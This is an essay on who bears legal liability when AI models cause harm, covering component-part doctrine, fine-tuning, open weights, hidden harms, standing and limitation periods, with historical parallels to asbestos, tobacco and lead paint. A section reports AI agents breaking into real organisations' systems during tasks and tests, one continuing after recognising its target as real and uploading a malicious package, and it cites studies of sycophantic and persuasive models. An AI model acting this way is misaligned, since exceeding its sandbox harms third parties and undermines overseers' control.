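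In *DeVries*, which applies only to maritime cases, the U.S. Supreme Court took a middle position. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a certain part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger. The Court rejected liability based on foreseeability alone, because manufacturers would have to imagine every possible combination of products, and users would receive too many warnings. It also rejected the "bare-metal defence", under which manufacturers would never be responsible for parts that others added.

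In the epilepsy example, this rule would apply most directly to the app maker, whose product cannot work without a model. The Court reasoned that the maker of the finished product usually knows its risks better than the parts supplier does. With AI, that knowledge is more evenly split. The app maker knows that its users have epilepsy, but the developer is more likely to know how often the model endorses reckless plans. The Court did not rule out that a parts supplier might sometimes have to warn too.

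According to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*, the Restatement generally requires suppliers to warn only about risks of the part itself. Excessive agreeableness is a risk of the model itself, so a developer that knows about it should at least tell its customers. It is less clear whether that would be enough, because *Ramos* left open whether the suppliers could rely on the foundry to warn its workers, and a warning to an app maker does little to protect a patient who never sees it.

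### When fine-tuning changes the behaviour

The developer's strongest defence is that someone else's fine-tuning caused the behaviour. An expert could test this by comparing four versions of the model: one with both parties' faults, one with only the developer's, one with only the fine-tuner's, and one with neither. Suppose the expert has 1,000 conversations with each version about reckless plans and counts how often it endorses them. The table gives three possible sets of results.

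| Pattern | Neither fault | Developer's fault only | Fine-tuner's fault only | Both faults, as sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning amplifies an inherited disposition | 30 | 90 | 60 | 300 |
| Fine-tuning creates the disposition | 30 | 40 | 280 | 300 |
| Two smaller faults add up | 30 | 110 | 110 | 190 |

This example assumes that neither fault prevents endorsements that would otherwise have occurred. If fine-tuning amplified an inherited disposition, removing the developer's fault would reduce the endorsements from 300 to 60, so there is an 80 per cent chance that any given endorsement depended on that fault. The figure for the fine-tuner's fault is 70 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because most of the endorsements needed both faults. Neither firm should then benefit from blaming the other, since each fault was probably necessary.

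If fine-tuning created the disposition, only 7 per cent of the endorsements depended on the developer's fault, and the developer should win.

The user does worst when two smaller faults add up. Together the faults account for 84 per cent of the endorsements, but each firm can show that its own fault was necessary for only 42 per cent, which is too few to prove that it probably caused the harm. A court might relax the but-for test to stop both firms from escaping liability. The user also has a claim against the app maker, which sold a product containing both faults. Strict liability for the whole product lets him prove that claim without separating the faults' effects, though the claim is of little use if the app maker has no money.

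Fine-tuning does not always clear the developer of liability, even if the original model behaved well. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o gave hostile answers to unrelated questions only after the researchers trained it on insecure code. A developer could blame whoever chose such odd training data. But if a model became dangerous after ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on conversations with life coaches, a plaintiff could argue that the original model was defective, like steel that cracks during normal welding. This argument seems good when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

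### Google's role in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death tested some of these rules on a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume her allegations were true. She alleged that two Google engineers developed LaMDA, a conversational model, and that Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which launched its chatbot about a year later. Google supplied the company with cloud computing from 2023. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and it rehired the founders.

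Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge nevertheless let the component-part claim proceed. She reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the chatbot's model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property to it. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led her son to read too much into its words.

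A Moody's commentary for insurers describes the ruling more broadly. It lists the allegation that Google built the model and made it publicly available among the facts that were sufficient, but the order indicates that making similar technology public would not have been enough.

The judge also accepted that Google might have substantially participated in the integration, largely because the chatbot could not have run without Google's cloud services and specialised chips. This part of the ruling seems weaker. A factory also needs electricity, but the power company does not take part in designing the factory's products. The judge distinguished an earlier case in which the court found that designing car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn was not substantial participation. Renting out computers seems further from product design than designing seats jointly with a carmaker.

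Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which does not require the model to be a component. She would have had to prove that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product and substantially assisted it. The judge thought that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew, and noted that Google had tailored its services to the company's needs. Few developers will know that much about a small customer, so this claim is unlikely to help the man with the epilepsy app. The case settled before either theory was tested at trial.

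### The rules in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. This applies only if the component made the product defective and was integrated under the product manufacturer's control, which includes integration that the product manufacturer authorised. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Neither can limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

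A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product manufacturer's instructions. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part it did not change. In the epilepsy example, the developer and the app maker would both be liable for an inherited disposition, while the fine-tuner's liability would depend on how much it had changed. The directive therefore leaves much of the dispute over fine-tuning unresolved, but the victim does not have to choose the right defendant when the developer and the app maker are both liable.

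California has barred a different defence since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that created the section, no defendant was known to have used such a defence successfully. Air Canada had tried a similar one after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about $812.

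TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators then amended it to clarify that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So the three firms behind the epilepsy app can still blame one another, though none of them can blame the model. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail", but the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition narrow, which seems more accurate. The law would make no difference when two smaller faults combine to cause harm and each firm denies that its own was necessary.

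### What happened to suppliers of medical implants

If it becomes easier to sue suppliers, they may leave the market. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made with a DuPont polymer began to fail. The small company that made the implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because these sales brought in little money compared with the legal risk.

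*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied this episode with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how an affected group and an unaffected group changed over the same period. The suppliers faced the lawsuits, but their higher liability risk led to a large fall in innovation in medical implants, which their customers made. It had no significant effect on patents for polymers.

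Foundation model developers could respond similarly. If the epilepsy app paid a developer $50,000 a year but created $200,000 of expected legal costs, the developer would cut the app off unless it could pay much more, even if the app prevented many seizures.

The comparison has limits. A developer can often retrain a model that is too agreeable, but DuPont could not have made the implants safe by improving a polymer that was suitable for its many other uses. Business customers are also a major market for AI developers. Even for implants, a fall in patents does not show that patients were worse off, because some of the missing devices might have been dangerous.

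Suing the company that controls the design may work better than suing its suppliers. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits over medical devices reduce the number of new products but appear to lead companies to develop safer ones. This supports holding a developer liable for dispositions it built into its model, and is a reason for caution about holding a company liable merely for supplying computing power.

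Congress responded to the shortage of implant materials with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The act lets suppliers leave most lawsuits early unless they made or sold the implant, or supplied something that did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications. A similar law for AI could protect developers whose models met their published specifications. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o might have failed that test, since OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy. But unlike a polymer's specifications, which can set measurable limits on strength or purity, OpenAI's guidelines set no maximum rate of flattery. Such a law would also give developers a reason to keep their specifications vague.

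### Open-weight models

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer may then have no contract with the app maker and may never learn that the app exists. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and victims may lack records of what the model wrote. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the situations that products liability may not cover.

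Under section 5, such a developer will almost never have participated in the integration, so the user would have to prove that the model itself was defective and that the developer was in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" components. A company that gives away a model to attract customers might meet the second requirement, but a university laboratory probably would not. The remark in *Garcia* about public technology would help the developer somewhat, but it concerned similar technology and not the actual weights. Publishing a model's weights is closer to distributing a component than to publishing its design.

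Fine-tuning gives the developer of a downloadable model an especially strong defence. Anyone can train the model's safeguards away, so the developer could argue that the version in the app was no longer its model. But the fact that others could have made the model worse is not a defence if the original was already too agreeable.

The European directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects and cannot pass the claim to the volunteers who wrote it. This gives the company a reason to test a free model carefully before using it. A large developer that releases weights as part of its business would probably not qualify for the exemption.

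Open weights have one advantage for plaintiffs. If the user can establish which model the app used, his expert can download the original and test whether it was too agreeable before the fine-tuner changed it, without the developer's help. Copies of a published model can remain available even after its developer loses interest in it, whereas OpenAI controls access to the old versions of GPT-4o.

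## Whether victims can sue over harm they do not notice

Rules that make it easier to prove a defect or a supplier's role help only people who already suspect that an AI model harmed them. Victims of a hidden failure often don't suspect this, and they can be unaware of the failure in three ways.

A victim may not know of the injury, like a company whose files an AI agent has copied. Other victims may know of the injury but not that an AI system played a part. In Abungu's example of the hospital agent, the family would know that the heart patient died waiting for surgery, but perhaps not that software had set his priority. Others may know both and see nothing wrong, because the influence felt like help. If a chatbot talks a man out of apologising to his brother, he may have the whole conversation on his phone and still think it was good advice.

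A company may well sue once it learns of a break-in. The man with the brother already knows all the facts, so he would see a reason to complain only if he changed his mind about the advice.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

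OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

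The damage seems to have been slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The portal was also old, and the government may protect patient records better.

Private companies were no better at noticing the harm in the cases that Anthropic found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a sealed environment. The environment was connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. In the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database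 with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. Automatic checks caught part of one attack when a public software registry removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded. By then, the package had been available for about an hour and 15 systems had run it.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by the outside firm Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google vice president saying "we ensured the three entities were made aware", which does not establish whether any of them had already noticed. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July, and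 Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

Services Australia and the two organisations Anthropic reached therefore all learned of the break-ins from the developer. Three cases are too few to show how often victims fail to notice a break-in. But Anthropic searched its own records rather than waiting for complaints, so its search could also have found break-ins that victims had noticed.

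OpenAI and Anthropic both began these reviews after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That visible incident led the companies to find several hidden ones, which supports Weil's worry about companies that eliminate warning shots.

Once a victim is told about a break-in, it also has a loss to sue over, because checking and repairing a system costs money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, counts such costs and lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. An organisation that never learns of the break-in does not incur these costs. The claim could still fail for lack of intent, since the act covers intentional access and Anthropic did not mean its models to reach real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 did eventually identify its target as real in its written reasoning and carried on, but it is unclear whether a court would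 attribute that to Anthropic.

### Influence that feels like help

A company that has been warned can search its systems, but a person whose opinion has changed has nothing similar to search, and experiments suggest that his own impressions are unreliable.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and shifted the writers' answers in a later attitude survey. The study measured a difference between groups, so it does not show which writers would have thought differently without the assistant.

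Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the subjects in advance and could win cash prizes. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a human.

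The fourth experiment let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had a conversation about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

Participants were bad at recognising when a persuader had misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A person could therefore leave a misleading conversation believing that it had informed them.

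Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 2,782 answered the policy questions, and among them the effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

This is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but less so about lasting harm. A man with epilepsy could suffer lasting harm if he believed a chatbot just long enough to stop taking his tablets. The experiments also did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, which matters for people who return to a chatbot every night. However, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what models can do, not what ordinary chatbots tend to do. Also, changing one's mind about a policy is not an injury.

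A participant who did suspect the AI would struggle to prove that it had made the difference. Of people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Ordinary persuasion is lawful, so a court might well compare the AI with a human persuader. That comparison gives a relative risk of between 1.4 and 2. On the usual calculation, the chance that a given convert would have resisted a human is then 29 to 50 per cent, which does not meet the "more likely than not" standard.

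In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used an automated tool to look for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand their moral judgements to the model or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even a much lower rate would affect many people, given how many use chatbots.

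The team also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had drawn on the same kind of rating. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a real desire to defer to someone else's judgement, in which case some of these users may have got what they wanted. Either way, people who have just approved of a conversation are unlikely to sue over it.

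A few users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what the user did next. They also had no comparison group of similar people who had not used Claude. Their study suggests that unnoticed harm is plausible on a large scale, but it does not establish how much occurs.

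### Injuries the law recognises

A user who came to resent a chatbot's influence would still need an injury that the law recognises, and a changed opinion is not one. A purchase he regrets is a financial loss, but he can seldom recover it unless the seller misled him.

Some courts are strict even with plaintiffs who know they have suffered, as in *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025). Tushnet (2025), in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*, explains that three of the plaintiffs had become addicted to online gambling and suffered financial and emotional harm. They complained about advertisements for "No Sweat" bets and about staff who urged heavy losers to keep playing. The false advertising claims failed because the plaintiffs had not identified a deception that caused their harm.

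The product liability claims failed because nobody alleged a physical injury. In a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*, Judge Denise Cote accepted that mental illness and distress are "real and severe" but found no authority for treating them as enough for a claim on their own. New York law compensates purely emotional harm in only three narrow situations, and she held that none applied. A chatbot user who only became isolated or anxious would face the same obstacle in her court.

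Other courts have been more receptive. According to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law*, a federal judge in Illinois said DraftKings's interface could be a product and allowed a consumer deception suit over "risk-free" bets to continue. But a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed another case, reasoning that betting sites owe no duty of care to players who might become addicted.

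Plaintiffs in federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged people whose names resembled those on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* reports that only 1,853 of the more than 8,000 class members had standing. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about those people to other businesses. The other members also had false flags in their files, but no outsider had seen them.

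JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains that the Court held that a mere risk of future harm could not support a claim for damages. The Court also doubted that a risk could injure people who did not know about it. A further claim about badly formatted letters failed for everyone except Sergio Ramirez because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them.

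Under *TransUnion*, people can have standing to sue over a harm they have not noticed. The 1,853 class members whose misleading reports were sent to businesses did not each have to show that they had noticed, because sending the reports was already a harm similar to defamation. Likewise, a user whose AI agent passed his private messages to strangers could have standing before he knew about it, provided somebody else started a class action. But someone who used an overly agreeable chatbot without any ill effect has no concrete harm to sue over. A user whose opinion changed probably lacks standing too, since courts look for a resemblance to a traditional injury and there is no obvious one.

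### When the time limit starts

Plaintiffs also have to sue in time, and American states commonly allow two or three years for a personal injury claim. If that period began with the injury, it would often run out before anyone discovered a hidden failure. Many states therefore apply a discovery rule, which starts the period when the victim knew, or reasonably could have known, about the injury and its likely cause.

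The rule can help someone who does not know that an AI system was involved. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a woman sued her surgeon over complications from a stomach operation and later learned that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned. The Supreme Court of California held that her time to sue the stapler's maker did not necessarily start until a reasonable investigation would have given her reason to suspect the stapler. The heart patient's family could make the same argument if they sued the hospital and then learned about the AI agent from its documents.

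The discovery rule is less helpful to someone who knows the facts but does not realize that they involve a wrong. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran knew that an antibiotic had damaged his hearing, but not that using it had been careless. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his time to sue the government ran from when he knew of the injury and its cause. A chatbot user has the transcript from the start, so a court could decide that the user should have connected the chatbot to the harm as soon as the harm occurred.

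Betting companies have raised a similar defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes suits by two Pennsylvania men, one of whom says he lost nearly $1.8 million on FanDuel after placing his first bet in 2020. Lawyers for FanDuel and DraftKings argue that both men knew of their addictions for longer than the two years the state allows for filing suit. The men could answer that knowing about an addiction is different from knowing that an app's design caused it. A court would find that answer harder to accept the longer they had used the app.

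The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more generous, giving victims three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company responsible for it. The three-year period would therefore not start for a user who had no reason to think that a chatbot's warmth was a defect.

The directive also sets an outer limit, normally ten years after the company put the product on the market or substantially modified it. The limit rises to 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear, as might happen in Lior's example of AI-assisted gene editing. The extension would probably not help a man who broke his hip and first suspected a chatbot 15 years later, because the injury appeared at once and only its cause was hidden.

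### Suits that need no victim who noticed

A state can sometimes sue when no victim will, as eight attorneys general did in their suit against OpenAI. Suing can also be much easier for a state than for a user. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. DraftKings (2025) relied partly on this kind of requirement when it asked a federal court to dismiss a private California suit. It argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged an injury, a defense it could not have raised against the state.

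Penalties can also cover harm that nobody can attribute. In the earlier example of ten million users, a disposition injured 400 of them and did $40 million of harm. A penalty of $4 per user would raise the same amount without anyone having to identify the 400.

However, the penalty is for a deceptive or unfair practice, not for the disposition itself. A developer that exaggerated the safety of a fairly harmless model might pay more than one that made no promises about a dangerous model. Developers could also respond by publishing less about how their models behave, which would make hidden failures harder to find.

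Statutory damages offer private plaintiffs a similar route, because the law sets a sum for each violation and plaintiffs do not have to prove the size of a loss. Illinois's law on biometric data, for example, sets $1,000 for a negligent violation. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had allegedly taken a boy's thumbprint without the consent the law requires. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the claim even though his mother alleged no further harm. *TransUnion* would keep many such claims out of federal court, but state courts set their own rules on standing.

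A legislature could use the same approach for AI by awarding a fixed sum to every user of a model whose developer had skipped a required safety test. One user who learned of the omission could then sue on behalf of all of them. The sum would be hard to set. At $100 each, ten million users would receive $1 billion for a disposition that caused $40 million of harm, and nearly all of it would go to users it had not harmed.

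Somebody also has to discover the violation. Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, so they could ask a developer to compare two versions of a model without waiting for a complaint. But they need some reason to ask. In the sycophancy episode they cite against OpenAI, users noticed the failure within days and the company described it publicly. An attorney general would have very little reason to ask about a disposition that users enjoyed and the developer had never measured.

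## What tobacco, asbestos and lead paint show about late liability

Asbestos, cigarettes and lead paint each injured people for decades before anyone won lasting damages from the manufacturers. The delays had different causes, and the manufacturers eventually paid very different amounts.

| In the United States | Asbestos | Cigarettes | Lead paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger well documented | 1930s | Early 1950s | 1920s |
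| Early suit against makers | 1966 | 1954 | 1987 |
| First win that lasted | 1973 | 1996 | 2013 |
| Main cost to makers | $70 billion by 2002, shared with insurers | $206 billion promised over 25 years | $305 million |
| Scale of harm | About 2,000 deaths a year from one cancer alone | Over 400,000 deaths a year in the 1990s | About 890,000 young children with raised blood lead in the early 1990s |

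### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that was popular as insulation because it resists fire. Inhaling its fibres can scar the lungs (asbestosis) and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. According to RAND, a research organisation, disease typically appears 20 to 40 years after first exposure.

The delay between exposure and disease misled researchers as well as workers. *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit appeals court decision that opened the way for asbestos suits, describes a 1945 study of insulation workers in naval shipyards. The study found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for most cases to show. In 1965 a team led by the physician Irving Selikoff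 published a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, as did over 90 per cent of those with more than 40 years' experience.

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In October 1969 he sued eleven manufacturers. His lawyer had already lost a similar case, filed in 1966 for another worker. The evidence indicated that none of the manufacturers had warned insulation workers or tested its products' effects on them. Borel died before the trial, where the jury set his damages at $79,436. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973, the year American asbestos use peaked, so many of the people who would later fall ill had already inhaled the fibres.

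Nobody could tell which company's asbestos dust had made Borel ill. The Fifth Circuit let the jury infer that every defendant had caused some of the injury, because he had often used each company's products and each exposure could add to the damage. Since nobody could divide the injury among the companies, each was liable for all of it.

Later courts had to decide how much exposure to one company's product was enough to establish causation. *The insubstantiality of the "substantial factor" test for causation* (Sanders) describes a popular test from *Lohrmann*, which requires the plaintiff to show regular exposure to a specific product, over an extended period, near where he worked. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court adopted a different test, which asks whether the exposure contributed substantially to the total dose that created the risk of cancer. The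 court declined to make each company disprove causation. It noted that most courts had refused to do this in asbestos cases, partly because the company responsible might not be in court and partly because some asbestos products were much more dangerous than others.

Stapleton (2009) fairly calls rules like these "explosive" in *The Two Explosive Proof-of-Causation Doctrines Central to Asbestos Claims*, because, combined with liability for the whole injury, they let plaintiffs pursue companies that had contributed only a little of the dust. Texas has since tightened its rule. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court held that proof of "any exposure" is not enough, even for mesothelioma, and generally required a plaintiff without direct evidence to show that the defendant's product more than doubled his risk.

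If courts apply that test to each company separately, all of them can escape liability. Suppose eight companies contributed equally to a worker's asbestos dose and together raised his risk of lung cancer fivefold. Asbestos is 80 per cent likely to have caused his cancer. But if risk rises in proportion to dose, each company's product alone would have raised his risk by only 50 per cent, so he could not meet the test against any of them. Someone who took similar bad advice from several chatbots could have the same problem.

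*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other defendants. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants kept 42 per cent after legal costs. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) cites two estimates that put the eventual total at between $200 billion and $275 billion.

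At least 73 companies facing large numbers of asbestos claims filed for bankruptcy between 1976 and mid-2004, including the largest producer, Johns-Manville, in 1982. Bankrupt companies typically set up trusts to pay current and future victims, but RAND reports that many trusts pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value. By the late 1990s, more than 90 per cent of new claimants had injuries other than cancer, and many could still carry on their daily lives normally. Their claims were legally valid, but paying them left less money for people who would fall seriously ill later.

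### Cigarettes

Studies published in the United States and Britain in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the tobacco companies replied with newspaper advertisements that questioned the evidence and promised to support research. Smokers began to sue that year, and for about four decades the companies paid them nothing.

For much of that time, proof of causation was not the main obstacle. The Surgeon General's 1964 report put the lung cancer death rate of male smokers at about ten times that of non-smokers. At that relative risk, smoking is about 90 per cent likely to have caused a given smoker's lung cancer. The tobacco companies still disputed the science, and also argued that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk. They made every case extremely expensive to pursue. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a jury in 1988 awarded $400,000 to the husband of a woman who had died of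 lung cancer, but found her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family eventually dropped the case.

Gifford (2006) observes in *The Death of Causation* that victims of cigarettes and asbestos often cannot identify the company whose product made them ill. Smokers who had changed brands faced this problem.

In 1994, journalists and researchers received documents that a paralegal had secretly copied while working for a law firm that represented the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. In one of them, from 1963, the company's general counsel described nicotine as addictive. Also in 1994, Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and most other states followed. Individual smokers began to win too. A Florida jury awarded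 Grady Carter $750,000 in 1996, and he eventually became the first smoker to collect.

States suing tobacco companies had two advantages over individual smokers. A state had not chosen to smoke, and it could claim its costs for a whole population without proving which patients' illnesses were caused by cigarettes. A 1994 Florida law expressly let the state prove causation with statistics.

The same approach could avoid the relative-risk threshold in AI cases. Suppose a state had paid $20,000 to treat each of the 1,400 injured users in the earlier example, or $28 million in total. None of the users could prove that the model caused their injury, but group statistics could show that it caused 400 of the injuries, which cost the state $8 million.

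Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The states gave up their own claims, but smokers could still sue. Philip Morris and its main competitors immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, so their customers bore much of the cost.

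Because the tobacco cases settled, few courts ruled on the states' legal theory. Federal appeals courts rejected very similar suits by union health funds because the funds' losses followed from the smokers' injuries and were therefore too indirect. The states may therefore have succeeded partly because of their political power and the tobacco companies' embarrassing documents. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer would not necessarily have either advantage.

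### Lead paint

White lead carbonate was once a common pigment in house paint. Children swallow flakes and dust from the paint, and even fairly small amounts of lead can reduce their intelligence. Several European countries restricted the pigment's use inside buildings in the early twentieth century, and an international convention did the same in 1921. American companies kept promoting it for homes. The federal government banned lead in household paint in 1978. One of the first suits against pigment makers was brought nine years later in Massachusetts, and it failed because the plaintiff could not show whose pigment had hurt her.

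Steven Thomas, a plaintiff in Wisconsin, could not identify which company made the lead pigment in his childhood homes. According to Quimbee's summary of *Thomas v. Mallett*, he was born in 1990 and lived in houses built between 1900 and 1905. The paint was generic, many companies had made the pigment, and the records of the houses were inadequate.

In July 2005 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let Thomas proceed anyway, by four votes to two, in *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett*. The court extended risk contribution, a doctrine it had created in 1984 for DES, the drug at issue in *Sindell*. Under it, a plaintiff who proves that white lead carbonate injured him can sue any company that negligently made or marketed it. The company must then show that it could not have supplied the pigment in his home. Unlike *Sindell*, risk contribution does not require the plaintiff to sue companies that together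 had a substantial share of the market, and it lets a jury consider fault as well as sales when dividing the damages.

The dissenters objected that companies could now be liable for pigment that they might not have made and that might not have hurt Thomas, over conduct that might be more than a century old. The industry also pointed out that Thomas already had some compensation. Coatings World (2005) quotes a critic who complained that the ruling obscured a landlord's $320,000 settlement. Thomas answered that the makers had committed a separate wrong by producing and promoting a toxic pigment, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed.

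The ruling removed the need to identify the maker, but Thomas still had to prove that the pigment had injured him, and a jury found for the companies in 2007. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) says that about 170 suits relied on the doctrine. Three went to trial in 2019 as test cases and produced a $6 million judgment, which a federal appeals court reversed two years later. The Wisconsin legislature had already abolished the doctrine for lead paint in 2011. According to Hamilton Consulting, the law was meant to apply to existing claims too, but the same appeals court held that this would violate the state constitution.

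Governments instead sued over lead paint as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. This let them seek money to remove the paint without proving each child's injury. Rhode Island sued in 1999, and in 2006 a jury found three companies liable for a clean-up the state expected to cost about $2.4 billion. The Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 2008. It held that the companies had not controlled the pigment when it hurt children, and that a child's injury from paint at home did not interfere with a public right.

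Ten Californian cities and counties did better in *People v. ConAgra*. In 2013 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court upheld liability in 2017, because the companies had promoted lead paint inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The governments did not have to match each company's pigment to particular houses. But the court limited the order to homes built before 1951, which reduced the fund to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, less than half of one per cent of what asbestos had cost by 2002.

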